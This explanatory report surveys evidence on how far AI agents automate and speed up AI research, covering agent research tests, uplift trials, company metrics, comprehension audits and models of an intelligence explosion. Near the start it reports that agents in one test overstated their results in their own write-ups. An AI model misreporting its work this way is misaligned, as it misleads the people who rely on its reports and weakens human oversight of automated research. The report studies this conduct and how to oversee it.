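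The score was the share of the human method's improvement that the agent's own method achieved. For example, if the human method raised a model's accuracy from 40% to 60%, an agent whose method raised it to 43% would score 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, so a company that relied on its agents' own reports could greatly overestimate the quality of their research.

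Owen and Bye also tested two newer models, which did better but still did not fully solve the task. These models already knew about the human technique, so their results cannot show whether they would have invented it. Every test of this kind soon runs into the same problem, because the human answer ends up in the training data of the next models.

The test covers a single demanding invention. People remember and publish the ideas that worked, so an ordinary researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of this one. The result is good evidence that the two models could not reliably produce a publishable advance by themselves, but weaker evidence that they were worse than a typical researcher at looking for one.

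In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used expert judges instead of a numerical target. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data given to models that work on tables.

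In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, an AI works on the same question as human researchers without seeing their answer. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

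The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"). But the agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed human help with only one software bug. Most of the colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

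The agents failed mostly because of poor research taste. They began with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data and presented the negative results as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents used less than half of their credit for running the model. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the drafts were not good enough, they added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

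Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test. The AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human experts, which Kirgis and colleagues saw as a possible route to improvement, because a reviewer that could reliably recognise good research could be used to train better AI researchers. Such a reviewer would supply part of the signal that Salvaggio says is missing from an automated loop. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise a good one.

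The study is limited because it covers only two questions and because its graders knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused them. Companies have since released stronger models.

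Non-blind grading may still be better than the main alternative, submitting AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 passed a workshop's acceptance threshold this way. But conference review is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the ones that get in, so when an AI-written paper is accepted, it helps to ask how many were submitted.

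Together, the two experiments are fairly strong evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not do all of AI research alone. They are much weaker evidence about how much those models could speed it up. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined metrics. If Clark is right that most progress comes from engineering, agents like these could greatly speed up a laboratory's work even if they failed every test of originality.

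### Timing people with and without AI

The best-known measurement of uplift is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

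The trial provides almost no evidence about uplift today, because it tested early-2025 tools on developers who knew their code so well that AI had less to add. Its lasting finding is the gap between how much the developers felt AI helped and its measured effect on their speed, which is a reason for caution about the staff surveys that companies cite.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested a speed-up instead, but the result was uncertain. Developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the trial was missing some of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR concluded that it had to change the trial's design.

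This problem will get worse as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it. One solution is to compare a newer model with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) run as fast as possible. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

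Because everyone does the same task, participants cannot hold back the tasks that suit AI best. The design also tests real engineering for AI research. But it measures the gain from one model to the next, not the full gain over working without AI, and it covers a single task with a clear numerical goal, where AI tends to do best. It also counts only active working time, not time spent waiting for chips, so research as a whole could speed up much less than the 1.8-fold measured on this script.

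### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | Claim it bears on | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Acceleration, and indirectly full automation | Whether AI is completing longer technical tasks, and how fast their length is growing | Estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on METR's January tasks, a new set of tasks can change the trend, and more chips can cause the same growth |
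| Public capabilities index | Acceleration | Whether the best released models gain more points per year than before | One score hides weak areas, and one company can speed up without moving the public trend |
| Tests on an organisation's real work | Full automation, indirectly | Whether high benchmark scores carry over to everyday jobs | The work may differ from that of an AI company |
| Epoch AI's invention test | Full automation | Whether AI can match a new human method that it has not seen | It covers one method, and newer models may already know the answer |
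| Shadow evaluations | Full automation | Whether experts think AI can answer an open research question well | Few questions, graders who know that AI did the work, and no measure of how much a company needs such research |
| Trials with and without AI | Uplift | Whether people really work faster with AI, whatever they feel | Results age quickly, and people hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI |
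| Trials comparing two models | Growth in uplift | How much more a newer model helps on the same task | No measure of total uplift, and one well-defined task may flatter AI |

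## Reading the evidence that only companies hold

Anthropic's June 2026 essay gave several internal measurements of how much Claude contributes to the company's work. Outsiders cannot recompute them, but the essay and its footnotes include enough detail about the methods for readers to judge what conclusions each measurement supports.

### What Anthropic measured

Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic was above 80% in May 2026, based on a count of the lines in the production codebase that the company's records attribute to Claude. Those records have gaps, and other software produced some of the remaining lines, so people probably typed well under a fifth of the code. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Either number is good evidence for the share claim as it applies to writing code. A line counts the same whether an engineer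 specified every detail or only named a goal, so the share doesn't show who made the decisions.

Anthropic calculated the eightfold rise in code per engineer by dividing merged lines by the number of people who had contributed code in the previous twelve months. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. That timing makes AI the likely cause. Anthropic concedes that lines of code measure quantity over quality, but says it doesn't reward staff for writing more of them. The eightfold figure is also an average, so a few people running many agents could raise it a great deal.

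In the March survey, 130 research staff compared their output with Mythos Preview to their output without AI. The comparison covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes jobs like Claude's 800 fixes. The median answer was four times as much output. Anthropic says this is probably too high, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has found that developers overestimate their gains. Respondents also had to imagine working without AI, which some of them no longer did. One employee told colleagues it had been "~5 months since I last wrote any code myself".

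Technical workers elsewhere gave lower estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), they estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier errors. Anthropic's researchers may gain more because they had a stronger model, but the two surveys asked different questions. The fourfold figure is best read as evidence that staff feel a large benefit.

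The training-speed task is more objective. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and that real training would speed up far less. The comparison between models is sound because the task stayed the same. It is strong evidence that Claude has become much better at pursuing a fixed numerical goal, but the task does not let Claude choose the goal.

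Another measurement comes closer to testing research taste. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour during real sessions from early 2026. In these sessions, researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Given only the work up to each moment, several Claude models proposed a next step. Another Claude, with access to how the session ended, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

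The models had an advantage because Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher went wrong. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If that rate applies to Mythos Preview, the model would beat researchers overall only if they went wrong in more than about 68% of their decisions (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50), which seems unlikely. The second test makes the Claude judge more credible, since a judge that always favoured Claude would not have preferred the human choice about 80% of the time. The results support a claim that newer models choose better than older ones at difficult moments, but not that Claude has better judgment than the researchers.

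Anthropic also used a Claude judge to measure how often Claude finishes a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Researchers may be correcting Claude less because it makes fewer mistakes or because they no longer check its work closely.

### From lines of code to uplift

To convert a count of code into uplift, we need to know what share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. Suppose it was half, or 20 hours of a 40-hour week, and the other 20 went on planning, analysis and meetings. If AI makes coding eight times faster, the same work takes 22.5 hours (2.5 + 20), an uplift of about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the uplift would only be two. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Anthropic says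 it has already run into such a limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

The calculation assumes that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If that were true, and researchers wrote only the code they needed, code output could at most double. Code output at Anthropic rose eightfold, so either extra code can partly replace other work, or much of the code is surplus.

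Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, explored the first possibility. Kwa (2026) starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics, which gives research output as

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work and *β* is the share of time that went on coding before AI. If code output grows *M* times and other work stays the same, total output grows M^β times. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

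Cobb-Douglas makes a particular assumption about how easily code can replace other work, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula. If AI makes each hour of coding *g* times as productive, the uplift *U* is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

and code output grows by g^σ / U^(σ−1). Setting that growth to eight gives the value of *g* that each elasticity requires. The case *σ* = 1 is Cobb-Douglas.

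| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so they could produce eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast. A smaller speed-up is enough when code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend most of the week coding. Kwa points out that this depends on a coincidence, since the effects cancel best when output has grown about 7.4 times, which is close to eight.

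The result is much more sensitive to *β*. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. In the Cobb-Douglas version, a coding share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3.

The new code may also be worth less than the old. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than code where mistakes are costly, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's uplift estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, a central value Kwa calls "sketchy", the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa adds that people now write code they barely need, such as an interactive diagram of a project's tasks, sometimes because it's fun.

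Kwa still thinks an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents is a reasonable central estimate, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. One objection is that the discounts multiply. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of it is nearly worthless, eight times the lines amounts to only 2.7 times the useful code, and the uplift is about 1.6. Another is that code for commercial products may win customers without speeding up research. Kwa's argument also assumes that researchers divide their time to best advance their research, so a critic who doubts that code can replace thinking could accept the mathematics and conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing too much code.

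In Kwa's defence, AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, so longer code cannot easily explain the rise to eight times the baseline by mid-2026. AI probably helps with other work too. If it makes that work just 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by using data it already has to replace the guess of 1.83 with a measurement. It could take samples of code written by Claude and by people, remove every line the programs don't need, and compare how much is left.

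Two people could accept the survey's fourfold figure for uplift and still disagree about whether Anthropic had passed its threshold, because estimates of how uplift affects progress differ. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which research speed grows with uplift to the power of 0.55 if compute stays the same. By this formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of 3.5. Cotra estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the labour. Her figure is higher partly because she also counts training compute.

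### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic also used a staff survey to argue, in its February 2026 risk report, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In a review published in May and based partly on non-public material from Anthropic, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

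METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the lack of detail in the possible answers, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Detail matters because somebody whose output had doubled would still answer "no" if asked only whether a model can replace a researcher. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative response, which matters more when there are few respondents.

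METR also criticized Anthropic's reasoning for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. METR thought such an acceleration could add to the danger.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options, and other kinds of evidence that could give earlier warning.

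METR's criticism of self-reports applies equally when the answers suggest rapid progress. The March poll had 130 respondents and asked them for a multiple, so it avoids some of the problems METR described, but it still depends on people's impressions of how much they would have done without AI.

### What companies could report instead

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure of automation than AI's share of its code. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company compiled about 15,000 research and development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated how far AI had automated it. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervised. By August, it led about 26% of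 the work, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

This index covers research as well as coding, so it is much better evidence for the share claim than a count of lines of code. Its main weakness is that Claude supplied the ratings, though people could check them by rating a random sample themselves. A deeper problem is that the fraction of work AI does is a poor guide to acceleration, because having AI changes what work a company does. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises this problem, and the 800 fixes illustrate it.

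*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that would give a fuller picture. Four track how a company uses its people, chips and money, and who makes its decisions.

How researchers spend their time would show whether they are moving from doing research to supervising it. Software on their computers, perhaps with an AI to classify what is on the screen, would record the time they spend on activities such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting AI and checking its output. The company would report the mean and median share of time for each activity. These figures would also test Kwa's argument, since the predicted share of time that researchers now spend coding ranges from 17% to 95% in his table, depending on the elasticity. But the software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and staff may object to it as surveillance. It also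 cannot measure how people worked before AI, so a company that starts now has to estimate its baseline from old records.

Compute distribution is how much calculation goes to each activity, including training, experiments, evaluation, serving customers and running AI agents for the company's own staff. Chan and colleagues suggest watching whether compute for the company's own agents grows faster than compute for customers, because company growth alone could increase both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports part of this information. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. These figures don't measure how much the agents achieve, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such metrics.

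Compute use can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. When OpenAI imposed security restrictions on its Astra model in August, the compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Use by other models rose by an amount equal to about 85% of that drop. A short sample could therefore mislead, and Anthropic's compute figures, published in September, cover a single week in July.

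Capital share is the percentage of research and development spending that goes on compute:

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

If AI takes over work from people, the capital share should rise. It is easy to calculate from existing accounts but hard to interpret. Suppose a company spends $600 million on research compute and $400 million on staff and everything else, for a capital share of 60%. If it then spends another $400 million on a larger training run, the share rises to 71% without any automation. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading it together with compute distribution, which would show whether the extra money went on training or on agents.

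The fourth metric, AI use in high-stakes decisions, is the most relevant to research taste. Staff would fill in a short survey whenever they approve a major step, such as launching a training run or dividing compute between teams. The survey would cover whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change, and how staff oversaw the AI. A company where AI writes all the code but people make these decisions is much further from full automation than one where managers routinely approve AI's plans. The answers are subjective, though, and heavy AI involvement doesn't show that the decisions were good.

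The reporting routes in the table follow Chan and colleagues' recommendations. The last column lists ways in which a company could exploit the definitions.

| Metric | Who could report it, and to whom | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | The company, to the public or an auditor, using software built by an independent group | Record the checking of AI output as ordinary debugging, or leave out the most automated teams |
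| Compute distribution | The company, confidentially to a government that might publish industry totals; outside researchers could publish rough estimates based on spending | Label the work of internal agents as "experiments", or choose a convenient week |
| Capital share | The company, confidentially to a government | Move salaries or chips in or out of the research budget, or change the internal price of compute |
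| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff, through a survey designed by an outside group; the company passes the results to a government or auditor in confidence | Define "high-stakes" narrowly, or let managers see individual answers |

A company could have reasons to distort the numbers in either direction. Chan and colleagues worry that it might understate automation to avoid government intervention, while one courting investors might overstate it. They suggest that outside organisations corroborate the results or collect the data themselves with a standard protocol. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, who would monitor metrics like these. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

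Accurate metrics could still give little warning. If AI automated everything except one essential task, such as setting the direction of research, progress might remain slow until AI learned that task too. Progress could then speed up sharply while the metrics hardly changed.

### Testing whether staff understand the work

None of these metrics shows whether the people who approve AI's work understand it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes him in support of a proposal to test directly whether people understand that research.

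Their audit resembles the oral defence of a thesis. An independent auditor with access to the company's code and documents picks a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The people responsible for it get short notice, so they have little time to cram, and then answer questions for up to about 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or produce answers.

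At least one person in the group has to be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the decisions behind it. The group also has to be familiar with the main results and how it reached them. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field knows. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. If the company fails, it has to pause releasing anything that depends on the work until its staff can show they understand it, though it can appeal. Bodkin and colleagues see this as an advantage over the metrics of Chan and colleagues, which don't specify how much automation is too much.

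A modest number of audits could detect a widespread problem. If a fraction *f* of all projects would fail an audit, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Finding at least one failure with 99% probability takes 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if one in twenty would.

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that reviewers were paying less attention in more than 2,000 open-source AI repositories. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with detectable AI use and by 54% for other changes. Over the same period, the amount of code the typical regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. Reviewers may therefore have been writing about as many comments as before on far more code. This is suggestive evidence that people examine each line less closely,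 but reviewers at AI companies may behave differently, and comments are only a rough sign of how well reviewers understand the code.

A comprehension audit would help evaluators judge self-improvement by testing whether human involvement is real. A company could truthfully report that people approve every experiment even if those people no longer understand what they are approving. The audit would not measure uplift or acceleration.

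Nobody has yet tried such an audit at a frontier company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. The pilot would not bind the company to stop any work. Two auditors would grade each session separately, with the aim that they agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found no gaps, it could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audit was too weak to expose what they didn't know. One way to tell would be to question staff about some work they had not done and see whether the auditors noticed.

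## Judging whether a speed-up will feed on itself

A company could prove that its models are improving twice as fast as before, and that AI is the main reason, without showing that an intelligence explosion has begun. AI may have given the company's researchers a single large boost, after which progress continues at the new speed or slows as the easy discoveries run out. In an explosion, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough that researchers find the next one sooner, even though it is harder to find.

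*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses this condition as a ratio, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. The ratio is the research productivity that an improvement adds, divided by the productivity lost because further progress has become harder. Above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. In the paper's basic model, hiring people or buying chips speeds up progress without changing the ratio, so fast progress doesn't prove that the loop amplifies itself. A loop that has only just passed 1 amplifies very slowly, so progress can still look ordinary after self-amplification has begun.

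### Three stages of the loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages:

1. Better AI provides more research labour, counting quality as well as quantity.
2. More labour adds to total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.
3. More research effort produces better AI.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wrote this after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. He considered what the estimate implied for each stage.

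Evidence on how much labour AI provides comes from uplift trials, staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time. Davidson now thinks the link between better AI and more research labour is much stronger than he used to think. Research labour at Anthropic seems to have grown very quickly, while its AI improved by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

How much extra labour adds to effort depends on how useful that labour is without extra compute. Anthropic's past year is a partial test, because growth in its training compute did not speed up. In the first version of his essay, Davidson wrote that this ruled out strong versions of the view that compute is a bottleneck. Six days later he wrote only that it counted against the most extreme version. The later claim is easier to defend, because faster growth in compute for experiments could explain some of the speed-up.

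To estimate how much AI improves with more research effort, researchers compare past growth in effort with past improvement in AI. Davidson raised his estimate a little because METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. People who doubt that AI caused the speed-up have to raise their estimate by more, because if AI, hiring and compute don't explain the faster progress, each unit of effort must be achieving more.

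Davidson concludes that the loop "could still go either way". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) draw a bolder conclusion from the same assessment. They expect AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, and an intelligence explosion the same year.

### The simplest model

Software quality, *S*, is how much AI ability a company gets from a given amount of compute. Cumulative effort, *I*, is all the research that has gone into the software so far. The returns parameter, *r*, links them:

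S = I^r

If *r* is 1, doubling cumulative effort doubles software quality. If *r* is 2, quality quadruples.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort it puts in each month grows in proportion to *S*. With *k* as a constant,

dI/dt = k × S

Together, the two equations give the growth rate of software quality:

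(dS/dt) / S = r × k × S^((r−1)/r)

When *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. When *r* is below 1, the exponent is negative, so software keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls.

Each doubling of *S* takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long. With *r* = 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times the effort and takes 0.89 times as long. With *r* = 0.8, it needs 2.38 times the effort and takes 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the fifth takes just under four months with *r* = 1.2 and a full year with *r* = 0.8.

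If *r* is slightly above 1, progress speeds up gradually at first. With *r* = 1.2 and the same six-month start, software would have to double about 20 times, over roughly four years, before it was improving ten times as fast. Even if *r* is below 1, the arrival of expert-level AI could speed up progress enormously before the pace fell. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one frontier company's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

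### How large r is

Most estimates of *r* come from historical data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compares growth in research effort, measured by the number of papers, with improvements in software efficiency in three fields of AI. Its central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, while those for computer vision and reinforcement learning both extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* also found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing.

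Chan and colleagues, who include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, calculate what such values would mean after full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. The three estimates of *r* average about 1.4, and at that value each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what is now a year's progress would take about five weeks.

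That result is faster than the simple formula gives because Chan and colleagues add a second parameter, an exponent on labour in the formula for research speed. They set it to 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would multiply research speed by 2.6. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this exponent is at most 1 in the standard economic model, because people working at the same time duplicate some work. With an exponent of 1 and the same *r*, each doubling would take 82% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

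Estimates of *r* from historical data could be too high or too low. Paper counts miss ideas from other fields, such as a technique in the transformer that grew out of computer vision. Compute also grew quickly in those years, so some of the apparent improvement in software may have come from larger models, which would make the true *r* lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make the true *r* higher.

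Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from OpenAI's own inputs. From late 2022, its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field tripled each year. They gave compute a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending. Taking natural logarithms of the growth factors gives *r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96.

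The most important correction is for compute, which accounts for much of the disagreement about *r*. Past research had growing amounts of both labour and compute, but a loop that runs on software alone has a fixed supply of chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour supplies only a third of research effort, the effective *r* is a third as large, which puts all their central estimates below 1. Chan and colleagues leave this correction out of their 17-month scenario.

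### A threshold for the loop as it is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a loop that still includes people could sustain an acceleration without growth in staff or compute. It multiplies three responses that are close to Davidson's stages: how much algorithms improve with more research, how much research effort rises with better AI, and how much AI improves with better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is above 1, so one very weak response can prevent it.

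One estimate takes the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. In Epoch AI's data, a 2.7-fold increase in compute is associated with a gain of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the estimate assumes that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Multiplying the return to research by 6.5 and by the proportional increase in research effort per ECI point then gives more than 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

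To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out when studies had not yet found a clear uplift from AI. If Anthropic's staff now get four times as much done with AI, as they estimated in the company's survey, each point raised their output by about 9%. That is below the threshold and probably too high, since staff tend to overestimate their gains and labour is only one part of research effort. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the value of a point has been rising, so an average over more than a year may understate what the newest models add.

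The comparison is sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, for which published estimates range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year. With the 10-fold estimate and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. A company could narrow this range by publishing how fast its algorithms improve and how it divides research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents.

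### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra reached her estimate of a tenfold uplift by working backwards from METR's finding. The inference rests on five assumptions:

1. Progress has roughly doubled, and AI is the main reason.
2. Progress means growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and training compute is growing no faster than before.
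3. Algorithms normally supply around half of that growth, so, as in Anthropic's own example, they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.
4. Labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and only labour has accelerated, which gives an uplift of four to nine.
5. Ideas have become harder to find, which raises the uplift to about ten.

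The first four assumptions fit into one formula. If progress is *p* times as fast, algorithms normally supply a share *a* of it, and labour has a weight *b* in research, the required uplift is

(1 + (p − 1)/a)^(1/b)

The table changes one value at a time. The speed-ups of 1.3 and 3 are the lowest and highest that would not surprise METR, according to Lifland and colleagues.

| Assumption | Speed-up in algorithms | Uplift in labour |
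|---|---|---|
| Progress doubles, algorithms supply half, labour has a weight of one half | 3 | 9 |
| Progress is only 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Progress is 3 times as fast | 5 | 25 |
| Algorithms normally supply two thirds of progress | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Labour has a weight of two thirds | 3 | 5.2 |
| Labour has a weight of one third | 3 | 27 |

The fifth assumption raises every figure in the last column. For example, if ideas had become 30% harder to find than they would otherwise be, research would need about 1.7 times (1.3²) as much labour. That would raise an uplift of six, near the middle of Cotra's range, to about ten.

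A tenfold uplift is like giving each researcher ten days of working time for every day that passes. Cotra points out that this differs from having ten times the staff, because people in large teams get in each other's way. She finds it striking that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve. The agreement is weak support, since the table is consistent with any uplift from about 3 to 27.

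The calculation also cannot test whether compute is a bottleneck, because it assumes an answer when it sets the weight of labour. A doubling of progress could come from a huge gain in labour if that weight is low, or from a modest gain if it is high. An independent measurement of uplift would help to distinguish these cases.

### Whether compute holds the loop back

Forethought interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on acceleration. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so a large increase in AI labour would not speed things up enormously.

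Economists express this objection using the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which here measures how easily labour can replace compute. If *σ* is below 1, even unlimited labour cannot speed up research past a certain limit without more compute. If labour and compute start with equal weight, that limit is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's speed, which is 2 times when *σ* is 0.5 and 32 times when it is 0.83. Davidson's 2025 essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reports that estimates of *σ* from the wider economy imply limits between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing gives a limit of about 5 times.

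Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research. He argues that unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the failures early, options that factories don't have. One commenter on the essay objects to the formula itself, arguing that if the whole field had consisted of one slow researcher, the same reasoning would have implied that billions of superintelligent machines could work only a few times faster than that person.

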